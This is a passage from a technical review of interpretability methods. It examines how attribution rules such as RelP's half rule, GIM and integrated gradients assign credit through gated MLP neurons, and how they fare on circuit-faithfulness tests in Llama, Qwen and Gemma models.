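Gerstner and Schütze's conditional enrichment neuron strengthens "review" when its gate detects that a verb should come next. If separate earlier neurons supply its two readings, freezing the gate gives a score of zero to any neuron whose only role in the circuit was to open that gate. That neuron drops out of the graph, along with any neurons and tokens that mattered only because they contributed to it. The remaining flows still add up to the logit, so checking their total does not reveal that part of the circuit is missing.

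Freezing the linear branch instead cuts off the neurons that supplied "review". A reader could then see why the neuron was active, but not where the word it promoted came from.

The half rule sums the two branches, which keeps both kinds of source but lets a source's credit through one branch cancel its credit through the other. In the worked neuron, B's share is −1.32 through the gate branch and 1.76 through the linear branch, for a total of 0.44, or 8% of the activation. A 10% threshold would therefore delete the edge, although each part alone is at least 25% of the activation in magnitude. The cancellation can also be exact. A source that adds −1 to the gate reading of 2 and 1.5 to the linear reading of 3 gets a share of zero, yet removing it would lower the activation by 1.00.

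Even a large edge can be ambiguous, because two edges with the same weight can give different results when their sources are changed. A's edge to the worked neuron is 4.84, of which 3.96 comes through the gate branch and 0.88 through the linear branch. Another neuron could have the same gate and linear readings, 2 and 3, and a source C that adds 0.67 to the gate reading and 4.5 to the linear reading. C's edge is also 4.84, but 0.88 comes through the gate branch and 3.96 through the linear branch. Ameisen and colleagues often test a graph by setting a feature to the opposite of its original value. Doing this to A changes its neuron's activation from 5.285 to −0.07, because the gate closes. For C, the activation changes to −2.64, because the gate stays open and the linear reading becomes negative.

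None of these rules shows why a neuron is inactive. With a gate reading of −10 and a linear reading of 5, the activation is about −0.002, and the sources that closed the gate get almost no credit. Ameisen and colleagues describe a similar problem in their graphs, which by default contain only active features. In one circuit, features for known names suppress a set of "can't answer" features, and the absence of those features affects the model's reply. They found this suppression by comparing prompts with known and unknown names. The same approach would work for a closed gate if one found a prompt on which the gate opens and attributed the difference.

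### Separate gate and linear edges

The cancelled and ambiguous edges both result from adding two numbers that a program could store separately. Each ordinary edge between two neurons could be split into a gate edge and a linear edge, weighted by what the source adds to each reading. For the neuron in the worked example, A would have a gate edge of 3 and a linear edge of 1, and B would have a gate edge of −1 and a linear edge of 2. An edge into a logit would stay single because the logit involves no product.

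With attention patterns and normalisation scales frozen, these weights are exact and don't depend on any rule for splitting the product. The rule is needed only to turn them into flow. With the sigmoid frozen and a weight of p on the linear branch, the flow from source i is

S_t × [p × u_i/u + (1 − p) × g_i/g]

A researcher who has saved the unpruned edges could therefore compare the half rule with either frozen-branch rule by recalculating the scores backwards through the graph, without running the model again. (When a reading is close to zero, its fraction becomes unstable, so it's safer to store the raw contributions than the fractions.)

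The main drawback is a larger graph. The 1,000 highest-scoring neurons in a model have up to about 500,000 edges among them, and separate edges would double this to about a million. A single backward pass now computes all the direct edges into one neuron. Separate edges would require two passes per neuron, or 514 instead of 257 for the neurons in the state-capital circuit. The number of labelled paths doubles at every gated neuron, but the graph stores only two edges for each step.

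Pruning also removes fewer edges. If the program applies its threshold to each labelled edge, both of B's edges stay in the graph, whereas the single edge would have been pruned. The change is meant to keep these edges, but it leaves more for a person to read. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit already has too many neurons to interpret easily. One compromise is to prune on the larger of the two parts and display a single edge, with the labels available on request.

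### Direct and total effects in Llama 3.1 8B

An edge from s to t can represent either the direct effect, which passes through no MLP in between, or the total effect over all routes. Arora and colleagues compute the direct effect by stopping the gradient at every intermediate MLP. The gradient can still flow through the residual stream and attention heads with frozen patterns.

Total effects count some credit more than once. Suppose neuron s supplies 1 unit of t's activation directly and 2 units through neuron u, and t has no other sources. The direct edges into t are 1 from s and 2 from u, which add up to t's activation of 3. The total effects are 3 from s and 2 from u, which add up to 5 because both include the 2 units that pass through u.

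The choice also determines how many products an edge can contain. A direct edge between two neurons crosses only the product in the target neuron. A total-effect edge can also cross one in every layer between them, so its single value can combine the distortions of many gated neurons.

Arora and colleagues compared the two on subject–verb agreement in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. They used four sentence patterns, some with a distracting noun, such as "The secretaries near the cars". For each pattern, they used 300 pairs of prompts to find the circuit and 40 to test it.

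They started from the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores, calculated the flow along every possible edge, and kept the largest flows by absolute value. They then ran the original model with everything outside the circuit set to its average activation. Circuit faithfulness is the fraction of the logit difference between the two verb forms that the circuit preserves, measured from a baseline in which every node is ablated. They also ablated the circuit itself and measured what was left, a score they call completeness. This is unrelated to the conservation of credit. A good circuit has a faithfulness near 1 and a completeness near 0.

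The direct edges did best, and a circuit with about 100,000 of them was over 80% faithful. Arora and colleagues also report "high completeness" for this circuit, which presumably means a good (low) score. The total-effect edges did worse, as did integrated gradients computed in ten steps along a path in the model's inputs.

It is unclear what share of the candidate edges the winning circuit contains. The paper calls its 100,000 edges 10% of the candidates, but also says there are up to 500,000 candidates, which would make it 20%. The candidate count is reasonable, because 1,000 neurons form 499,500 pairs. The 10% would be right if each pair were counted in both directions, but the paper doesn't explain the figure. Either way, the circuit averages about 100 edges per starting neuron.

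The experiment supports stopping the gradient at intermediate MLPs, but it doesn't test the half rule, because the two versions that differ only in whether they stop the gradient both use that rule. Arora and colleagues also didn't try freezing a whole branch. They justify halving with the algebra of conservation, supported by good results for the method as a whole.

### The Texas circuit

In the state-capital circuit, the model has to connect Dallas to Texas, and Texas to Austin, to answer the question about Dallas. Arora and colleagues scored the neurons by their total effect on the output and weighted the edges by direct effect.

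From the 257 neurons that passed the threshold, they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which another language model had written earlier. They sorted the 23 neurons by hand into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match the ones Anthropic researchers had found with transcoder features in a different model.

They then tested the groups by multiplying each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state. A single neuron in the "say a capital" group was enough to change the top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions.

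These are interventions on the real model, so they are good evidence that the neurons matter. They are weaker evidence about the edges, because a rule could identify the right neurons and still give the wrong connections between them, or confuse a source that opened a neuron's gate with one that supplied its content.

Arora and colleagues mark each neuron with the sign of its activation, and 13 of the 23 are negative, including the one that could change the answer by itself. A strongly negative activation usually means that the gate is open and the linear reading is negative. For these neurons, it would be useful to know which sources opened the gate and which made the linear reading negative, but a single edge weight combines the two effects.

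Arora and colleagues excluded 12 neurons from the graph by hand, each from a different layer, because they appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many token positions. They judged that these neurons carry no useful information about the task because they are always active. Excluding them makes the graph easier to read, but the remaining edges no longer account for all the credit. An always-active neuron could also help keep other neurons' gates open, which would be part of how the circuit works even if it isn't specific to capitals.

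This manual step is needed partly because the graph explains a value instead of a difference. The Texas graph uses zero as its baseline, so a neuron with a large constant activation can get a large score. In a comparison between two prompts, a neuron with the same activation on both would get no credit.

### Credit over long distances

*ADAG* automates the steps that Arora and colleagues did by hand. For each neuron, it records how much of the activation comes from each input token and how much the neuron contributes to each candidate output. It then groups neurons with similar records and uses a language model to describe each group.

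On the Texas question, the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting a group related to Dallas and Texas to zero lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Removing a group that promotes the first token of a capital's name made the model answer "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%. Most of the other groups had little effect on their own.

The method uses these records because nearby tokens often don't explain why a neuron activates. In one experiment, *ADAG* took 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found the passages of web text that activated them most strongly. The preceding eight tokens explained most neurons well only in the first three layers. In deeper layers, more of the attribution went to earlier tokens.

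Neurons can also have distant effects on the output. *ADAG* identified the neuron in each layer that contributed most to the next token. In the first layer, this neuron was at an earlier token position than the prediction more than half the time.

These measurements trace credit through many layers, so they depend on how the method treats each gated product. *ADAG* uses the half rule. Without it, routes through more MLPs would gain weight. It's unclear whether this would make the neurons look more or less local, and *ADAG* doesn't repeat the measurements with another rule. *ADAG* also leaves out the start-of-text token, which would otherwise receive most of the credit in later layers. The paper's tentative explanation is that attention heads often attend to the first token when no other token is relevant.

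The rule can also affect how neurons are grouped, because *ADAG* compares them by the cosine similarity of their records. If A and B were two input tokens, the record of the neuron in the worked example would be (1.76, 3.52) with the gate frozen and (7.93, −2.64) with the linear branch frozen. Their cosine similarity is only 0.14, so the same neuron could easily end up in different groups under the two rules.

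### Replacing the gated layer with transcoders

Transcoders, which are trained to replace MLPs, avoid the problem by removing the product from the graph. In the cross-layer version that Ameisen and colleagues train, each feature reads the residual stream once and is active if the result is above a threshold. An active feature adds a vector to the reconstructed MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones. Training penalises reconstruction errors and the number of active features.

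When attention patterns and normalisation scales are frozen, each edge into a feature is a source's activation times a fixed weight, and the edges add up exactly to the feature's reading. This step doesn't need the half rule, because each feature has only one reading and nothing multiplies it by another. It also can't leave out control sources or cause a doubling at every layer.

Ameisen and colleagues don't discuss gated layers, but they train the transcoder only on the MLP's input and output, not on g or u. This implies that the transcoder has to approximate the effect of the multiplication with features that each apply a threshold to one weighted sum. Whatever these features can't reproduce becomes reconstruction error.

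Ameisen and colleagues use what they call the "parallelogram constraint" to explain why a model needs an intermediate step to add numbers. Suppose one source takes the value a or b, and another takes the value c or d. A feature's input is a weighted sum of the sources, so its inputs for (a, c) and (b, d) have the same total as its inputs for (a, d) and (b, c). If the feature is active for the first two pairs, it must therefore be active for at least one of the others.

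It doesn't always hold for a gated neuron. Suppose a adds 2 to the gate reading only, and b adds 2 to the linear reading only. Suppose also that c adds −1 to the gate reading and 1 to the linear reading, while d adds 1 to the gate reading and −1 to the linear reading.

| Pair | Gate reading | Linear reading | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and c | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| b and d | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| a and d | 3 | −1 | −2.86 |
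| b and c | −1 | 3 | −0.81 |

The neuron is positive for exactly these two pairs, and a transcoder would need at least two features to do the same, for example one for each pair. The resulting graph might be easier to read, because each feature would have a clear meaning. But it would show a and c as two positive inputs to a feature, without showing that in the original neuron a opened the gate while c partly closed it and supplied the content.

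The reconstruction errors appear in the graph as error nodes, which have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the trace stops there. In Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoders, the normalised error was about 11.5% for a small 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one extreme case, a request for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, and the graph couldn't show why the model refused. An error node doesn't show whether the missing part was a gate, its content or something else.

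The edges are also exact only for the transcoder, which may compute its outputs differently from the model. To check, Ameisen and colleagues changed features and compared how the transcoder version and the original model responded. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A graph's estimate of how much one feature influences another was still a useful guide to the effect of removing the first feature, with a rank correlation of 0.72.

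Transcoders also have to be trained for each model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that this takes about 210 hours on an H100 GPU for Gemma 2 2B and 3,844 hours for the 9B version. Tracing the original neurons requires no such training and produces no error nodes, but the researcher has to choose a rule for the gate.

It isn't clear whether transcoders or neurons give better graphs. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders clearly outperformed neurons on measures of interpretability and on how much of the computation the graph explained. They set all neuron activations below a threshold to zero for that comparison. Arora and colleagues object that the comparison is unfair because it never applies gradient-based tracing to the model's neurons.

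## Tests on gated language models

Most experiments on gated transformers test the half rule only as part of RelP. RelP usually beats ordinary gradients in these tests, but it changes several parts of the backward pass at once, so its success is weaker evidence for the half rule itself.

### Indirect objects in Qwen2 and Gemma 2

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues measured how closely RelP approximates activation patching on indirect object identification (IOI), using 100 pairs of prompts built from templates. A typical prompt is "After John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a book to", and the model should answer "Mary". The second prompt in each pair swaps the names, so the right answer becomes "John". The metric is the difference between the two names' logits.

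The tests compared attribution patching and RelP with activation patching on the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs. Each of these is a vector, so its score was the sum of its coordinates' scores. The comparison used the Pearson correlation between each method's estimates and the activation patching results.

Five of the eight models in the test have no gates, including GPT-2 Large, where the correlation for MLP outputs rose the most (from 0.006 to 0.956). The other three do test the half rule:

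| Model | Method | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 0.5B | Attribution patching | 0.684 | 0.933 | 0.717 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | RelP | 0.922 | 0.965 | 0.981 |
| Qwen2 7B | Attribution patching | 0.230 | 0.395 | 0.471 |
| Qwen2 7B | RelP | 0.549 | 0.569 | 0.622 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Attribution patching | 0.391 | 0.942 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 2 2B | RelP | 0.769 | 0.956 | 0.952 |

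RelP did better than attribution patching in all nine comparisons, but its results for Qwen2 7B are poor. For that model's MLP outputs, a straight-line fit to RelP's estimates explains 39% of the variation in the real effects (the squared correlation), compared with 22% for attribution patching. For the residual stream, the figures are 30% and 5%. Qwen2 7B is the largest model in the test and the closest in size to the Llama model that Arora and colleagues study. With only one model of that size, we can't tell whether size is the reason for the poor results.

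RelP's rules include freezing the attention weights, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues didn't apply that rule here. In the gated models, RelP therefore differs from attribution patching in how it treats the normalisation scale, the activation function and the gate. In the ungated models, it differs only in the first two, so those models are a rough control for the effect of the gate rule.

For MLP outputs, the average gain in correlation was 0.62 in the five ungated models and 0.15 in the three gated ones. The gated models had less room to improve, because attribution patching already did fairly well on them. For the residual stream, the gated models gained more, with an average of 0.31 compared with 0.18 for the ungated ones. The half rule could explain this larger gain, but the gated models also differ from GPT-2 and Pythia in their normalisation, training data and other design choices.

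None of these scores is for an individual gated neuron. Patching an MLP's output replaces what the layer has already computed, so the half rule only affects how the estimate passes back through later MLPs. The same paper also tests individual neurons and learned features on subject–verb agreement, but in Pythia 70M, which has no gates.

### Subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora and colleagues ran the main test on individual gated neurons. They used the same model, prompts and ablation as in their edge experiment, but scored every neuron and kept the k with the highest scores.

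With RelP, a circuit of about 200 neurons was enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. The model has roughly 450,000 MLP neurons at each token position. Integrated gradients needed more neurons to match this, and it took ten backward passes compared with one for RelP.

RelP also improved faithfulness when the nodes were coordinates of the MLP outputs or the residual stream. It helped slightly with features from sparse autoencoders trained on MLP outputs, but not with those trained on the residual stream. With integrated gradients, autoencoder features had given smaller circuits than neurons. Arora and colleagues conclude that RelP closes this remaining gap.

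They repeated the test without the second prompt, scoring each neuron against a baseline of zero. RelP again needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients, whether they set the excluded neurons to their averages or to zero. Its advantage therefore doesn't depend on carefully matched prompts.

RelP beats integrated gradients even though the version that Arora and colleagues use, IG-activations, gives the exact effect of changing one neuron if it takes enough steps. Ten steps may be too few in a deep model. The test also ablates almost every neuron at once, so it doesn't quite measure the effect of changing one neuron while the others stay intact.

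Whether integrated gradients or the half rule selects the better circuit depends on the circuit's size. Suppose A supplies only a gate reading of 2 and B supplies only a linear reading of 3, so their neuron contributes 5.285 to a logit. A third source, C, adds 4 to the logit directly. Removing either A or B alone lowers the logit by the full 5.285, so integrated gradients ranks both above C. The half rule gives A and B 2.64 each and ranks C first. C is the best choice for a circuit of one source, because A or B alone contributes nothing. For a circuit of two, A and B are the best pair, and the half rule misses them by choosing C first.

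Integrated gradients also finds sensible neurons without any rule for the gate. In an appendix on that method, Arora and colleagues examined a 500-neuron circuit for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars". At the subject, one of the top neurons was active on plural nouns in several languages. At the last word before the verb, the top neurons were mostly in the final layers and appeared to encode whether the coming verb would be singular or plural.

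Arora and colleagues ran further checks on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, whose MLPs are also gated. Circuits of MLP activations were again much smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, about 100 times smaller in the 2B model. They were competitive with autoencoder features, including, in the 2B model, those from a larger autoencoder with 65,000 features. These results support using neurons as nodes in another family of models. However, the written results compare types of node, not attribution methods, and RelP doesn't appear in them, so they provide no clear evidence about the half rule.

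### A tie on the benchmark

Arora and colleagues also tested RelP on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public set of tasks for comparing circuit-finding methods. Besides IOI, it includes arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions split into an easy and a challenging set. Each method ranks the edges between components. The benchmark then builds circuits of different sizes from the ranking, replaces everything outside each circuit with its value from another prompt, and measures faithfulness.

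The score in the table is the average distance between the circuit's faithfulness and 1 over all circuit sizes, so lower is better. The results are for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | IOI | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Science, easy | Science, challenging | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
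| Integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Integrated gradients (activations) | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Random | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

RelP's average on the benchmark equals that of plain edge attribution patching, which uses the model's true gradients, although the paper's main text describes RelP as the best-performing method. RelP ranks first alone only on the challenging science questions, and it ties for first on IOI and arithmetic.

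Even the tie may overstate RelP's performance, because Arora and colleagues used RelP's gradients in both plain attribution patching and a version that takes several steps, then reported only the best-performing variant. The figures for the other methods come from the benchmark's own paper.

The benchmark is also a coarse test of a gate rule. Its nodes are whole attention heads and whole MLPs, so it can't show whether a method scores the neurons within an MLP correctly. The half rule can still affect the ranking, because a gradient from the output passes through the gates of later MLPs.

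### GIM and the choice of score

A related method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), does much better on another of the benchmark's scores. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) introduce it in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. GIM keeps the form of edge attribution patching but makes three changes to the backward pass, including freezing the normalisation scale and halving the gradient at three products: queries times keys, attention weights times values, and one branch of the gated MLP times the other.

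GIM's third change is to recompute the attention softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass, which spreads the attention weights more evenly and keeps the gradient from vanishing. The gradient can vanish when a head divides its attention equally between two tokens with identical value vectors. Lowering one token's attention score only shifts weight to the other, so the output stays the same and the gradient for each score is zero, even though lowering both scores could change the output a great deal. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair and found it in every input they examined.

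GIM doesn't change the activation function, so it halves the credit but keeps the tangent slope. In the original worked neuron, this would give A 5.79 and B 0.13, for a total of 5.91, or 1.12 times the activation. RelP also halves the credit, but it uses a different rule for a gated neuron, and its shares of 4.84 and 0.44 add up to exactly the activation, 5.285.

Edin and colleagues report the area under the faithfulness curve, where higher is better. GIM averages 1.66 over the five tasks on Llama 3.1 8B, and edge attribution patching averages 0.80. But edge attribution patching ties for the best average in the earlier table, which covers the same model and tasks with a different measure. Edin and colleagues find that GIM performs only about as well as integrated gradients on that measure.

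The two scores measure different things. The area under the curve is higher for circuits that contain only components that help the right answer. Such a circuit can be more confident than the full model, which is how GIM reaches 3.54 on IOI in Gemma 2 2B, but a circuit that strengthens the behaviour this much isn't a close copy of the model.

The distance from 1 penalises that excess, but it ranks edges by the absolute size of their scores, ignoring their signs. Edin and colleagues object that it can penalise a method for correctly finding strong opposing components, because including them early lowers the circuit's faithfulness.

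Neither score is very informative about small circuits. The benchmark measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the edges and calculates an area from these measurements, so circuits with at least 20% of the edges cover 80% of the area's width. Researchers usually want far smaller circuits, and a rule that improved only those would barely change either score.

### Isolating the gate

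To find out which of their changes mattered, Edin and colleagues removed them one at a time. They did this when scoring input tokens, because it takes less computation than finding circuits. They replaced the highest-scoring tokens with a blank and measured the average fall in the model's output as a fraction of its original value, so higher is better. All five models in this test have gated MLPs. The table averages the results over six datasets:

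| Model | Full GIM | Without halving | Scale not frozen | Ordinary softmax gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

Halving had the largest effect in four of the five models. The average over all models fell from 0.67 to 0.36 without halving, to 0.55 without freezing the scale, and to 0.66 with the ordinary softmax gradient. Edin and colleagues also ran the opposite test, replacing the lowest-scoring tokens first. Removing the halving made the results worse for every model and dataset in both tests.

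This experiment is the strongest evidence in a gated transformer that halving at products helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of halving at the gate because it turns off all three halvings together. Two of them are in attention, where they halve the credit that passes through a head's values but not the credit that stays in the residual stream. Removing them would change the balance between these routes even in a model without gates. Running the same experiment on GPT-2, which has no gates, would show how much of the effect comes from attention alone, but the published version includes only gated models.

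Edin and colleagues themselves call the halving an oversimplification. They note that dividing by 2 is too coarse when one component contributes much more to one factor of a product than to the other.

Two other experiments come close to isolating the gate. Jantsch and colleagues varied the weights of the two MLP branches while holding attention fixed. The weights always add up to 1, so the experiment compares ways of dividing the credit but doesn't test the version that doubles it. The ablation in *MambaLRP* removes only the gate's correction, but it uses Mamba, which isn't a transformer.

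None of these experiments compares results with and without the half rule at a transformer's gates while keeping everything else the same. Repeating the IOI test on Qwen2 without the rule would provide this comparison and need only one more backward pass for each pair of prompts.

Such a test should measure each layer separately. The last layer has no MLP after it, so the half rule can't change its neurons' scores. A neuron in the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B can reach the output through up to 31 later MLPs, so its score could change a lot. If the rule matters in practice, removing it should push more neurons from early layers into the top 200.

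### What the scores can't detect

Correlation doesn't depend on overall scale, so it can reveal doubling only when some components' credit passes through more gates than others'. In the earlier graph of three paths to a logit, removing the tokens one at a time lowers the logit by 4, 3 and 2. The scores without halving are 4, 6 and 8, which have a correlation of −1 with those drops.

A few large effects can also dominate a Pearson correlation. When Jantsch and colleagues compared their scores for attention heads with activation patching, the rank correlation over all heads was much lower than the Pearson correlation, but among the heads with a real effect it was about 0.91 and the signs always agreed. A high Pearson correlation is therefore good evidence that a method finds the important components, but weaker evidence that it scores the rest correctly.

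Ablation tests use even less of the information in the scores. The agreement test depends only on which neurons are in the top k, so two rules that select the same neurons get the same faithfulness, even if they assign different shares. In the worked example, the half rule and freezing the linear branch both rank A first, so a test that keeps one source can't distinguish them, even though B raises the activation under one rule and lowers it under the other.

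The tests also don't check whether a source acted through the gate branch or the linear branch. That would require patching the two readings separately and comparing the results with the two sets of frozen-branch shares.
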